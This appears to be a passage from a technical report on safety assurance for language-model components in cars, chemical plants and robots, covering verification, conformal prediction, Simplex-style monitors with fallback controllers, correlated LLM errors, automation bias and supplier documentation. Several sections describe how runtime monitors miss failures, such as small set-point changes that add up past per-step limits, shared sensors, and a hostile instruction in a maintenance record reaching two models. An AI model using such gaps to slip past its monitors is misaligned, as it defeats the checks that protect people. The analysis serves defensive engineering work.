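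The robot results are the clearest evidence that high scores may not hold when conditions change. OpenVLA scored 97.1% in scenes that closely resembled its training examples. When LIBERO-Plus, a 2025 variation of the same benchmark, moved the camera or changed the robot's starting position, success rates fell from about 95% to below 30%. Changing the wording of the instructions made little difference, but further tests suggested that this was because the models were largely ignoring the words. A robot that has memorised the usual task for each scene will score well on such tests but fail when asked to do something else.

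Vyas and Mercangöz's simulated acetone plant provides a full closed-loop test because each of the agents' requests changes the readings they receive next. Such a simulator can repeatedly reproduce a blocked valve or a failing condenser without endangering anyone. Its results apply to the faults built into it.

The other tests for plants used small samples. Taukoor and colleagues tested LLMs on single machine-safety judgements, without a closed loop, and the best model got 13 of 15 pairs right. That result is consistent with a true success rate from 60% to 98%.

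### What a proof can establish

A test checks one input at a time, whereas *formal verification* uses mathematics to check every input in a range. Engineers specify the range and a property that the output must have. A verification program then proves that the property holds for the whole range, finds an input that breaks it, or runs out of time.

As an example, suppose a very small network reads the reactor temperature x in °C, computes h = max(0, 0.5x − 60), and proposes cooling water at 40 − h °C. For any x from 160 to 170 °C, h is between 20 and 25, so the proposed water temperature is between 15 and 20 °C. This proves the bound for every temperature in the range, which testing could not do because there are infinitely many.

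In a larger network, these ranges widen from layer to layer until they are too broad to prove anything. The program then has to split the problem into cases. Each max(0, …) unit is either on or off, so k undecided units give up to 2ᵏ cases. Good verification programs avoid examining most of them, but the work can still grow quickly.

In 2017, researchers proved properties of networks with 300 such units that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions. The inputs were a few numbers with a clear physical meaning, such as the distance to the other aircraft. By 2022, the annual competition for verification programs included an image classifier with about 138 million parameters, but the programs only had to check whether small changes to particular pixels of one picture could change the label. Alpamayo 2 Edge has about 15 times as many parameters as that classifier, and its language network uses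 multiplications between inputs, which are harder to bound.

Besides size, an obstacle to proof is that an LLM produces an answer over many steps, and a proof about one step does not cover the whole answer. Language also has no natural equivalent of a numerical range such as "all temperatures from 160 to 170". Engineers can list variations of "stop here please", but they cannot write a formula that covers every phrase with the same meaning.

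Proofs about the surrounding software can be possible for much larger models, as when Qin and colleagues proved that scores were repeatable, but they do not show that the model behaves safely.

"Drives safely" is even harder to state as a property. A proof that the car never hits a pedestrian needs a mathematical definition of a pedestrian in terms of the model's inputs, which are millions of pixel values. Engineers use a learned model to recognise pedestrians largely because they cannot write that definition. They could start instead from a list of objects and positions, but the proof would then assume that the list was correct and would not cover perception errors. They would also need to define what other drivers may do. No car can guarantee that it will avoid a collision if other drivers may do anything, but a proof that assumes everyone follows the rules leaves out many real crashes.

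Littlewood and Strigini pointed out in 1993 that a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its environment, and that this description may not match the real world. Bloomfield and Rushby regard current proposals for "Guaranteed Safe AI" as speculative. Proof works best for narrow limits, such as a maximum set-point, but a few lines of conventional code can reject values above that maximum and are much easier to verify than the LLM.

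### A guarantee about uncertainty

*Conformal prediction* replaces the model's single answer with a set of answers that is guaranteed to contain the right one at a chosen rate, such as 95% of the time. It does not prove that a particular answer is right, but it can be used without knowing how the model works.

To apply conformal prediction to the car assistant, engineers collect 999 commands for which people have agreed on the right manoeuvre. For each command, they take the probability the model gave to that manoeuvre and subtract it from one, so a high result means the model gave the right manoeuvre a low probability. They sort the 999 results from lowest to highest and take the 950th. If it is 0.80, the assistant will from then on keep every manoeuvre to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.20.

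In the earlier sampling example, the model gave 0.67 to changing lane, 0.24 to slowing down and 0.09 to stopping. The set would contain the first two, and the assistant could ask the driver which one to carry out. A confident model usually produces sets with one manoeuvre. A poor model produces large sets, so the assistant has to ask the driver more often, but the guarantee still holds.

If the new command comes from the same source as the 999, its result is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it falls within the first 950 is therefore at least 95%. This condition is called *exchangeability*, which means that shuffling the old and new commands together would not change how likely they are.

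The guarantee is an average over all commands, so it can hide a dangerous weakness. If orders to stop make up 2% of commands, the assistant could leave the right manoeuvre out of the set every time a driver says "stop" and still reach 95% overall. The set in the example above does not include stopping, so it fails if stopping was the right manoeuvre. Engineers can calibrate the assistant separately for each manoeuvre, but they need enough examples of each.

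Conformal prediction also needs more labelled examples as the tolerated error rate falls. A useful guarantee that its prediction set misses the right manoeuvre no more than once in 1,000 commands needs at least 999 labelled examples, and a guarantee of no more than once in a million needs at least 999,999.

The guarantee no longer holds when conditions change. If the carmaker expands into a region where the accent is unfamiliar to the model, and a tenth of all commands now come from drivers it cannot understand, the rate could fall from 95% to 85.5% and the method would not detect the drop. A new model produces different probabilities, so the old threshold of 0.20 is no longer valid. Closed-loop driving causes a less obvious problem because each manoeuvre affects the next scene, so successive scenes are not exchangeable. An attacker can lower the rate the most, by searching for commands whose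 sets leave out the right manoeuvre and using only those.

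## Monitors, fallback control and human approval

Neither testing nor proof can yet show that a language model is reliable enough for the stricter integrity levels, so engineers try to keep the machine safe even when the model is wrong. The model proposes an action, a simpler component checks it, and a conventional controller can take over. Often a person must also approve the action. The value of each protection depends largely on whether it can fail at the same time as the model and for the same reason.

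### The Simplex arrangement

Engineers call this design *Simplex*. They first used it to try out new, complex controllers on safety-critical machines, as Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*. In the car assistant, one cycle would run as follows:

1. The sensors report the car's speed and the positions of nearby vehicles.
2. The LLM component proposes a manoeuvre.
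3. The monitor predicts where the manoeuvre would take the car, and checks whether the fallback controller could still bring it to safety from there.
4. If it could, the manoeuvre goes ahead. If it could not, or if no proposal has arrived in time, the fallback controller takes over.
5. The LLM component regains control only when the car is well clear of the limit, so that control does not flip back and forth.

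The monitor has to switch to the fallback while the fallback still works, so checking only whether the car is in danger now is not enough. When a car travelling at 20 m/s is 30 metres behind a stationary lorry, ordinary braking can no longer stop it in time. For the reactor, the limit for switching is the highest temperature from which full cooling can still overcome the heat of the reaction.

The fallback controller can be less capable than the model. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls this asymmetry fundamental to Simplex. The car's fallback only has to keep the car in its lane and slow it down, not understand speech. Engineers know how to build such a controller to ASIL D.

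Nesti and colleagues built the arrangement into a small rover that a neural network drove along a corridor at up to 3 m/s. The monitor and the fallback ran in an isolated part of the same computer and measured distances with lidar. As the rover approached an obstacle, they limited its speed to 1.5 m/s, then to 1 m/s, and then stopped it until a person confirmed that it could continue. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the system triggered a stop within one 100-millisecond cycle. They also simulated an attack that doubled the network's speed commands. The rover still finished the course because the monitor and fallback slowed it wherever the walls were close.

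The rover's network was tiny compared with an LLM. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) calls it an open question how to adapt such methods to language models, whose failures come from faulty reasoning rather than broken hardware or explicit logic errors. The cause of the failure matters little for physical limits, because a monitor that measures the distance to a wall works the same way whatever sent the rover towards it. Adapting the methods is much harder when the dangerous output is text.

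### Why the monitor cannot wait for the model

A car that brakes at a constant rate a from speed v travels a distance of v²/(2a) before it stops. At 20 m/s (72 km/h) and 6 m/s², that is 400/12, or about 33 metres. The car also travels 20 metres for every second before the brakes act.

| Delay before braking | Distance during the delay | Total stopping distance | If an obstacle appears 60 m ahead |
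|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 10 m | 43 m | The car stops 17 m short of it |
| 3 s | 60 m | 93 m | The car hits it at the full 20 m/s |

GPT-5.2 took about three seconds on average to respond in the York tests. If a monitor requested a new plan from the model, or even a reason, the car would use up the whole available distance before it began to slow. The monitor therefore needs its own sensor readings and a direct connection to the brakes, and it must treat a late response as a failure.

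Engineers also have to include the monitor's own delay and the time the brakes need to build up pressure in the distance at which the monitor switches to the fallback controller. A monitor that runs every 100 milliseconds can add two metres at this speed. To save time, the fallback controller can compute and store a path to safety before the car starts a manoeuvre. The car then follows that path if the next proposal is late or unsafe.

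### Checking a plan against a rule

"Keep a safe distance" is too vague for a monitor to check. *Temporal logic* makes such rules precise by adding operators for time to ordinary logic. The most useful are G ("always", from "globally") and F ("eventually", from "finally"). With them, an engineer can write the rule as:

G (a vehicle is ahead → gap > safe distance)

The arrow means "implies". The safe distance must be long enough for the car to stop even if the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly:

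safe distance = v²/2b − u²/2c + vt

Here v and b are the car's speed and maximum braking rate, u and c are those of the vehicle ahead, and t is the car's reaction time. *SanDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025), a system for checking an LLM's driving decisions, uses this form.

Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s, 40 metres behind a lorry that holds a steady 16 m/s. The car can brake at 6 m/s² and the lorry at 8 m/s², and the reaction time is half a second. The driver says "go faster", and the model proposes accelerating at 1 m/s². The monitor evaluates that plan second by second and compares it with slowing down at 2 m/s².

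| Time | Accelerate: gap | Safe distance | Margin | Slow down: gap | Safe distance | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 40.0 m | 27.3 m | +12.7 m | 40.0 m | 27.3 m | +12.7 m |
| 1 s | 35.5 m | 31.3 m | +4.3 m | 37.0 m | 20.0 m | +17.0 m |
| 2 s | 30.0 m | 35.3 m | −5.3 m | 36.0 m | 13.3 m | +22.7 m |
| 3 s | 23.5 m | 39.6 m | −16.1 m | 37.0 m | 7.3 m | +29.7 m |

The rule must *always* hold, so one negative margin is enough to reject a plan. In the accelerating plan, the car never touches the lorry, but from two seconds on it could not stop in time if the lorry braked hard. The smallest margin also measures how well a plan satisfies the rule. It is −16.1 metres for accelerating and +12.7 metres for slowing down.

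This check covers one predicted future, in which the lorry keeps its speed. Lin and colleagues go further with *reachability analysis*, which computes all the positions and speeds the car could reach while carrying out an action, then removes those where the car breaks a rule or could overlap with another vehicle. If none are left at some moment, the car has no safe way to carry out the action.

In one test, the car was approaching a junction at 7.7 m/s with the instruction "drive faster". GPT-4o ranked three proposals: accelerate into the right lane, move into the right lane at the same speed, and slow down in the current lane. The analysis rejected the first two because each led to a collision, and accepted the third. When the researchers added formal traffic rules, the third failed too, because the car was already going too fast to keep a safe distance without braking abruptly. The system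 then used its fallback plan and stopped the car.

The check took 0.033 seconds on average, while GPT-4o took 5.56 seconds to answer. A vehicle moving at 20 m/s would travel 0.7 metres during the check and 111 metres while waiting for GPT-4o.

The researchers then simulated busy motorways, with 30 runs in each of three traffic settings. DiLu, an earlier LLM driving system without this check, avoided collisions in 93%, 53% and 77% of runs. SanDRA had no collisions when it allowed for every movement other vehicles could make within assumed limits. When it considered only the other vehicles' most likely paths and left out the traffic rules, it avoided collisions in 73% to 83% of runs.

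The lack of collisions is only modest evidence by itself. Ninety independent runs without a collision would rule out only collision rates above about 3% per run, and these runs lasted six seconds each and used ten random starting situations per setting. The proof behind the check is much stronger evidence, but it holds only if the other vehicles stay within the assumed limits and the car has their correct positions, which the simulator supplied in these tests.

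### What a short list of commands achieves

Lin and colleagues limited the model to four choices of speed (keep, accelerate, decelerate, stop) and three of lane (stay, left, right), giving 12 combinations. Each choice has an exact definition in temporal logic. For example, "stop" means that the car eventually comes to a standstill and then stays stopped. A free-text answer would first have to be translated into temporal logic, and the translation could be wrong.

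Software can also check every option on a list this short. The researchers found that checking all 12 combinations took less time than GPT-4o took to answer. An engineer could therefore run the check first and offer the model only the safe combinations. The software could then recheck the model's choice, because the traffic will have moved in the meantime.

The list of permitted commands does not help the model choose well among them. "Change lane left" is a permitted command, and the monitor will pass it if the lane is free, even if the driver asked the car to stop. A proposal from the plant adviser may be acceptable in one role and not in another. *ADMITBench* distinguishes models that may only advise, models that may propose limited corrections for a person to approve, and models that may act within a fixed range. Bad sensor data can narrow a model's authority during an incident, but the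 model cannot widen it by generating an argument that the situation demands more.

Commands to robots are often ambiguous. For example, "go to the storeroom" can mean several routes. *GARV* (2026) describes a checker that examines all the routes a plan allows and produces either a certificate or a route that breaks a rule. A VLA model that outputs continuous movements does not provide a short list of routes to check. *Specification-Aware Distribution Shaping for Robotics Foundation Models* (2026) describes an earlier method, SafeDec, that adjusts the scores of possible actions while the model is choosing, making actions likely to break a rule less probable.

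*STeP* (Torshizi, Singh and colleagues, 2026) translates a robot's instructions into temporal logic rules, monitors whether the robot follows them as it moves, and uses any violation to make a new plan. The robot completed its task safely in 80% of trials across 49 combinations of task and constraint. That is useful for a research robot, but the other 20% of trials ended with the task unfinished or done unsafely.

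### Splitting an ASIL between two parts

ISO 26262 lets a carmaker divide a safety requirement between two redundant parts and develop each to a lower grade. This is called *ASIL decomposition*. An ASIL D requirement can become C plus A, B plus B, or D plus QM, the grade for ordinary quality management. Each part must be able to meet the requirement without the other.

Nobody has shown how to develop an LLM even to ASIL A, so the only split that fits assigns QM to the LLM component and the full ASIL D to the monitor and fallback controller. Decomposition lets the carmaker use a model that it cannot certify, but it does not make the monitor cheaper.

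The split is valid only if the parts are independent. No single cause, such as a power cut or a dirty lens, may disable both, and a failure in one must not spread to the other. In Nesti and colleagues' rover, the two sides had separate processor cores, memory and network ports, so a crash or an attack on the neural network's side could not easily reach the monitor. But the neural network and the monitor both used distances from the same lidar, so a failure to detect a glass door would have misled both.

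Kirchner, Purschke and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems*, suggest building redundancy into the model itself, with a separate network for each sensor and a shared part that combines the results. They have not tested the concept and leave verifying independence to future work. The shared part is a weak point because a fault there would affect every sensor's contribution.

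### Why two small probabilities do not simply multiply

Suppose the LLM component proposes a dangerous manoeuvre in one of every 1,000 situations, and the monitor misses one of every 1,000 dangerous manoeuvres. If the two failures were independent, a dangerous manoeuvre would get past the monitor in one situation in a million.

Now suppose both rely on one camera, and low sun blinds it in one situation in 10,000. Let c be the probability of this shared cause, and q₁ and q₂ the probabilities that each part fails for its own reasons:

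probability that both fail = c + (1 − c) × q₁ × q₂

If c is 0.0001 and each q is about 0.0009, each part still fails once in 1,000, but the result is about 0.000101, or one in 9,900. This is about 100 times higher than the product of the two failure rates. Making the monitor's software ten times more reliable would hardly change the figure, because nearly all of it comes from the camera.

Separate sensors reduce c but do not remove it. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that engineers cannot feasibly confirm that two perception systems fail independently, because some scenes are hard for any system to interpret. Combining different sensors can also introduce new faults. In 2018, an Uber test car in Arizona killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road. Its software first detected her more than five seconds before the impact, but kept changing her classification between "vehicle", "other",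 "bicycle" and "unknown", so it never established where she was going.

Bloomfield and Rushby prefer layers of protection like those in nuclear power stations. An ordinary control system runs the plant, a limitation system brings it back when it drifts, and a simple, highly assured shutdown system acts last. In a car, the middle layer could be a second AI system dedicated to safety. Engineers would claim little or no reliability for it, but it would reduce how often the crude emergency brake is needed. If the main system classified an object ahead as a cardboard box and planned to drive over it, the middle layer could change lane so that the emergency system would not have to brake hard.

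### Whether two language models count as independent

A second LLM can check the first, but it may miss errors that it would make itself. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. In one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas random guessing would have produced 33%. In another set, the figures were 42% and 13%.

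More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Buying models from two suppliers therefore does not guarantee that their errors will differ. Two models from separate companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports similar results for forecasting. The errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, while those of human forecasters typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3.

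These figures come from exam questions and forecasts, so they do not give the rate for driving commands. Suppose, for illustration, that two models each choose the wrong manoeuvre once in 100 commands, and the car acts only if they agree. If their errors were independent and each chose at random among three wrong manoeuvres, they would agree on a wrong one about once in 30,000 commands. If the second model were wrong in half of the cases where the first was, and chose the same wrong manoeuvre in 60% of those, they would agree on a wrong one about once in 333 commands.

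A hostile instruction in a maintenance record could also reach both models. A second LLM may still catch some mistakes, and a company could reasonably use one for that, but it should not count as an independent layer in a risk assessment.

### Ninety runs at an intersection

*DURA-CPS* (Srinivasan, Patapati et al., 2025) tested an LLM with a monitor and a fallback in the CARLA driving simulator. A fine-tuned Llama model with 11 billion parameters chose manoeuvres such as "wait" or "yield" at a four-way intersection without traffic lights. A monitor predicted the paths of nearby vehicles and pedestrians. If a manoeuvre would bring the car too close to one of them, a simple rule applied the emergency brake. The researchers ran each of six scenarios 15 times.

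| Scenario | Runs with a monitor alert | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Light traffic | 1 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Congested traffic | 3 of 15 | 1 of 15 |
| Vehicles arriving from several directions | 5 of 15 | 2 of 15 |
| Attack: a vehicle that does not exist | 13 of 15 | 1 of 15 |
| Attack: a false path for a real vehicle | 9 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| Pedestrian crossing | 4 of 15 | 1 of 15 |
| All | 35 of 90 (38.9%) | 8 of 90 (8.9%) |

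Braking failed mainly when the danger developed too quickly or when another vehicle came from the side. In the second case, a car that brakes in an intersection may stop in the other vehicle's path. In the first attack, the model often braked or swerved abruptly for a non-existent vehicle, although the camera image showed that none was there. The monitor flagged these manoeuvres as unsafe, but the only available response was to brake harder. In the second attack, the model became so cautious that in three runs the car got stuck until the simulation ended.

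The study has no runs with the monitor switched off, so it cannot show how many collisions the monitor prevented. The researchers judged this by inspecting near misses instead. They also paused the simulation at every 100-millisecond step until the model had computed its answer. Real traffic would have kept moving, and the results would probably have been worse.

Fifteen runs are too few to estimate the collision rate in a single scenario precisely. With no collisions in 15 runs, the true rate in light traffic could still be as high as 18%, at 95% confidence. With three in 15, it could be anywhere from 4% to 48%. The difference between these two scenarios could also be due to chance, since if they were equally dangerous, all three collisions would fall in the second one about one time in nine. The overall rate of 8.9% has an uncertainty range of roughly 4% to 17%, and it depends on the mix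 of scenarios the researchers chose.

The result still shows a flaw in the design. When the monitor flagged a proposed manoeuvre as dangerous, the fallback braked whether or not braking would help. SanDRA computes a fallback plan in parallel with the model's proposals, so the plan is ready before the car needs it.

### When stopping is not safe

An emergency stop is a poor fallback for many machines. An aircraft cannot stop in the air, a walking robot falls over if it loses power, and a reactor can keep heating up after the feed valve has closed. Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, list three responses. The machine can go to a safe state, switch to a backup that keeps it running, or continue with reduced performance, as when a car slows, leaves a larger gap and asks the driver to take over.

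Lin and colleagues allow the fallback plan on a motorway to end with the vehicle still moving, provided a proven cruise controller can then keep following traffic at a safe distance. This requires a more complicated fallback controller, which engineers must verify to the same integrity level. In the plant, the equivalent might be a controller that keeps cooling the reactor for hours, with its own power supply and temperature sensor.

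### Dangers that a limit does not catch

A monitor needs to limit the total change to a set-point as well as each step, because small errors can add up. If a plant's monitor only rejects changes of more than 1 °C, an adviser that raises the set-point by 0.5 °C every ten minutes will pass each check and raise it by 24 °C in an eight-hour shift.

A monitor that checks each reading separately can miss harm that accumulates. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that most monitors check for local dangers, such as collisions, but not whether a command leaves the rest of the journey feasible. A car could take several detours, each harmless by itself, and end up without enough charge to leave a tunnel. *ADMITBench* simulates the consequences of industrial advice over a minimum period that the model under test cannot shorten.

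False information is harder for a monitor to catch than an unsafe command. If an LLM adviser tells an operator that a high temperature reading comes from a faulty sensor, the monitor cannot check that claim against a temperature limit. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026) found LLM explanations of an energy grid that were well formed but wrong, though the study did not test whether operators would believe them.

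*ADMITBench* addresses part of this problem by requiring each proposal to cite its evidence and judging the action separately from the diagnosis. A model may correctly identify a cooling failure and still recommend something dangerous. It may also be unsure of the cause and rightly recommend holding the process steady, checking a sensor or calling a supervisor. The framework accepts all three of these recommendations as valid. It rejects any proposal that fails a safety check, however well the proposal does on the others.

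A monitor can also miss errors in what the model perceives. Yang and Wang tested one on a conventional network that detects pedestrians. The rule required the network to detect any pedestrian within 30 metres with at least 80% confidence in at least 90% of camera frames. In 100 difficult simulated scenes, the network broke this rule 31 times without any internal warning, and the monitor caught 29 of those failures. It missed two in which the network confidently labelled the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue.

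Under a proposed new rule, a pedestrian must never carry the label "statue". A simulator can check this because it has a record of which objects are pedestrians. A car on the road has no such record, so the monitor would need a second, independent way to recognise people.

### Monitors that intervene too often

A stricter monitor prevents more accidents but also interrupts more safe actions. When Lin and colleagues included traffic rules in their check, the fallback was active in about 26% of time steps, compared with 4% to 8% without them. In the least dense traffic, the distance travelled fell from 114 to 86 metres. This was partly because many simulations began with the cars too close together.

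Fraunhofer IKS's *Sicherheitsarchitektur für KI-Komponenten in der Produktion* (2026) reports the same conflict for a simulated robot arm that shared its workspace with a person. Across 10,000 scenarios, every added protection improved safety, and using all of them together worked best. Some interventions stopped a movement that the AI would have completed safely, but the institute considered the loss of productivity acceptable. The arm used a neural network trained by trial and error, not an LLM.

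False alarms have to be extremely rare because monitors check so often. A monitor that runs ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If one check in a million produces a false alarm, the car will brake for no reason about once every 28 hours of driving, and a driver behind may not expect it. Yang and Wang's monitor gave no false alarms in 100 ordinary scenes, but that result is also consistent with false alarms in up to 3.6% of scenes.

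People tend to look for ways to switch off a monitor that annoys them. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest using several simple monitors, each designed for one situation, such as dense traffic or an open motorway, and a reliable detector to select between them. Each monitor could then have tighter limits without as many false alarms, but the car would depend on the detector to choose correctly.

### Whether human approval counts as protection

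Many companies rely on a person as the final check, and the cyber-security agencies want a person involved when AI actively controls a plant. Experiments on drivers and control-room operators who receive an LLM's advice are scarce, so most of the evidence comes from other work.

People tend to accept a machine's output and discount evidence against it, which is called *automation bias*. The most worrying results come from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists read 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

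Other experiments found a smaller effect. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the public followed wrong AI advice in 9.0% of cases and cadets at the US military academy at West Point did so in 3.9%. The participants made their own identification before they saw the advice, which may have helped them reject it when it was wrong. A plant could copy this by asking the operator to enter a set-point before the adviser's proposal appears.

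People who notice an AI system's error may also fail to act on it. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. They caught 44% of the errors the researchers had planted, including 55% of the largest but only 29% of the smallest, and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. Even when they disagreed with the AI, they rarely changed their own ratings.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when correcting it took extra work, or when they had a favourable view of AI. It would therefore be a bad design for a control room to let operators accept a proposal with a button but require a long form to reject it.

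Some researchers doubt that automation bias is as strong among professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. All four tested experts on tasks that matched their jobs, while many of the others used online workers with little reason to care about the answer. But the radiologists were also experts doing a familiar task, and the effect on them was large. Experience probably helps, but a company cannot assume it is enough to prevent the bias.

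An LLM's fluency may increase over-reliance. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), which compared an LLM chat with an ordinary dashboard for industrial tasks, cites earlier studies that linked over-reliance to harder tasks and more elaborate explanations. Its own experiment measured how willing people said they were to rely on each system, not how often they accepted wrong advice.

People can also misread a situation when their instruments are right. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the 1989 Kegworth air crash in England, in which several instruments correctly showed a fault in the left engine. The pilots believed that smoke in the cabin indicated a fault in the right engine, so they shut that one down and continued on the damaged one. Forty-seven people died. An LLM that supports an operator's mistaken theory could make such an error harder to correct.

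Response time also limits human approval. None of these experiments measured how fast people respond to a physical emergency, but the braking figures show that a driver at 20 m/s who takes three seconds to notice a wrong manoeuvre and start braking will travel 93 metres before stopping. Approval can work for a change of route or a set-point that takes an hour to have an effect, but it cannot protect against a sudden swerve.

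If plant operators caught only 44% of wrong set-points, the detection rate of the experts in *EduPanel*, the illustrative 0.5 wrong set-points a year would fall to 0.28. That is a reduction by a factor of 1.8, whereas engineers usually assume a factor of 10 in layers of protection analysis. The 44% comes from teaching videos, so 1.8 is not an estimate for a real plant. But a company that wants to claim a factor of 10 for human approval has to produce its own evidence.

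*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) proposes *reliance drills*, in which a company deliberately plants errors in the AI's output under safe conditions and records whether operators catch them. To show with 95% confidence that they miss fewer than 1 in 10 errors, operators would have to catch 29 independent errors without missing any. Operators who know that a drill is under way will be more alert than usual.

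Operators also need a reading that does not come through the LLM, enough time to use it, and a system that leaves the set-point unchanged if they do not respond. Unless all these conditions hold and drill results are good, the risk assessment should give human approval no credit, and the monitor, safety function and relief valve must meet the target without it.

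## Bought-in models, updates and monitoring in service

A monitor and a fallback controller limit the harm a wrong output can do, but the risk assessment still relies on assumptions about the model, such as how often it proposes a dangerous set-point. The deployer has to justify those assumptions, although it usually did not choose the training data or see the developer's internal tests. The deployer also has to show that the assumptions still hold after the model, the prompt or the plant changes.

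### What the deployer needs and what it gets

*What's Your Context* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2025) separates upstream considerations, about the general-purpose model, from downstream ones, about its use in a particular setting. A carmaker can produce the downstream evidence itself, for example by measuring how the assistant responds to drivers when it runs on the car's own computer. But only the upstream developer knows what the training data contained, which failures its own tests found and what it has changed since the last version.

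Developers publish some of this in *system cards*, the reports that accompany new models. These mostly cover what *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (2025) calls upstream safety, which means shaping models to be safe or aligned with human values in general. A card may report how often a model helps with a cyber-attack but not how often it refuses to stop a car, which a carmaker needs to know.

In the EU, developers of general-purpose models must also inform the companies that build on their models. Developers can use the EU's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) to show that they comply. Signatories update their documentation for new model versions and keep the old documentation for ten years after the model reaches the market. The code's *Model Documentation Form* marks which entries go to deployers and which go only to the authorities.

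| Evidence the deployer needs | What the form gives it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Exact identity of the model | Name and list of versions | A file hash (a digital fingerprint) or proof of the server address, which only authorities receive |
| Content of the training data | Type, origin and cleaning methods | Subject areas and languages covered, which only authorities receive |
| Purpose of the model | Intended or prohibited uses, and suitable or unsuitable kinds of system | The main design choices in training, which only authorities receive |
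| Failure rates | No entry | Test results for commands like the deployer's own |
| Longest delay | No entry | Measurements on the hardware in the car or plant |
| Warning of a change | Updated documentation | Notice before the change takes effect |

The legal minimum in the European Commission's *Annex XII* is similar and also omits test results. Article 53 of the AI Act, as reproduced by the legal information service Better Regulation, requires developers to document their evaluation results and give them to the authorities on request, so a regulator may be able to read results that the carmaker cannot.

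Deployers can ask for more information, and signatories normally have to answer within 14 days. But signatories may protect trade secrets, and they only have to provide what a deployer needs in order to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to comply with the AI Act. A developer could argue that this doesn't include evidence for ISO 26262.

The rest has to come from the supply contract. These contracts are rarely public, so it is hard to know how much developers concede. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise plant operators to negotiate for details of the AI features, a list of software components, and notice if the supplier finds that the AI can give improper advice. They also suggest asking whether the product can run on site and under what conditions the operator can switch its AI off. A safety engineer would also want the contract to guarantee advance notice of changes and to set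 a date until which the current version will remain available.

### Three routes for parts that somebody else developed

A chipmaker cannot redesign its chip for every car, so it develops the chip for an assumed use. ISO 26262 calls such a part a *safety element out of context*. The safety team at the chipmaker Novosense, interviewed for the article by 董, describes how the companies divide the work. The chipmaker shows that the chip meets its ASIL under the stated assumptions, the system supplier shows that the assumptions hold in the actual system, and the carmaker shows that the vehicle meets its safety goals. Disputes usually concern the assumptions. For example, the chipmaker may calculate the chip's safety figures on the assumption that an external timer detects when the chip has frozen. If the system supplier uses an internal timer instead, the figures no longer apply.

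The chipmaker's step fails for a general-purpose LLM because its developer neither assumed a use in a vehicle nor met an ASIL. The developer of a driving model could still state the camera positions, languages, computer and delay for which it tested the model, and the carmaker could check each one. That would be useful even where the monitor is assigned the whole ASIL and the LLM component is rated only QM. Novosense's team recommends a *development interface agreement*, which records who delivers each piece of evidence and who confirms it.

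A *proven-in-use* argument relies on a part's service record. Salako and Muhammad list it among the ways ISO 26262 allows companies to justify existing software. The part and its use must stay essentially the same, so millions of chatbot conversations would not count towards the service record of a car assistant. The standard requires about 12 million hours without a safety-relevant incident for ASIL A, and about 1.2 billion for ASIL D. A fleet of 100,000 cars, each driving for an hour a day, would take four months to reach the ASIL A figure and 33 years to reach the ASIL D figure.

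An on-board model with fixed weights could therefore accumulate enough hours for ASIL A. The requirement for a complete record of incidents is harder to meet. If the assistant ignores "stop" and the driver brakes, the driver will probably not report it, so a lack of complaints does not prove that there were no failures.

IEC 61508 also lets a company assess existing software whose developer did not follow the standard. In the 2010 edition, the company needs a precise specification of what the software must do in its new role, evidence from its design and testing, and an account of how it could fail. The company must also show that functions the system does not need cannot interfere with safety. An LLM's weights do not meet these conditions, because engineers cannot precisely specify what the model must do with open-ended requests and cannot separate the behaviour they need from the rest.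 The program that runs the model could qualify this way, though a large program would need a lot of evidence.

### Controlling changes

A plant's LLM adviser that searches a library and copies passages into its prompt may answer differently after somebody uploads a new manual, even though the model is the same. To control changes, engineers should therefore give one version number to the whole combination of model, prompt, documents, settings, hardware and software.

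Before each change, they analyse which hazards and requirements it could affect. With an LLM they can seldom rule many out, so a reasonable minimum would be:

| Change | Example | Retest |
|---|---|---|
| Model | An upgrade from the developer | Every safety test and every threshold |
| Prompt | One added sentence | Every safety test |
| Retrieved documents | A new edition of the reactor manual | Questions that could retrieve the manual, and a sample of others |
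| Decoding settings | A higher temperature | Repeated runs of every safety-relevant command |
| Hardware or serving software | A different graphics processor | Delays, and a replay of old tests to find changed answers |

The company can then release the new version in stages. At first it runs beside the old one without controlling anything, and engineers review the cases where the two disagree. The company then deploys it to a few cars or one production line, and finally to the whole fleet or plant. At every stage, the company must be able to restore the old version, including its prompt and documents, because a prompt written for the new model may not suit the old one. Engineers should test this rollback before they need it.

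### How much an update can change

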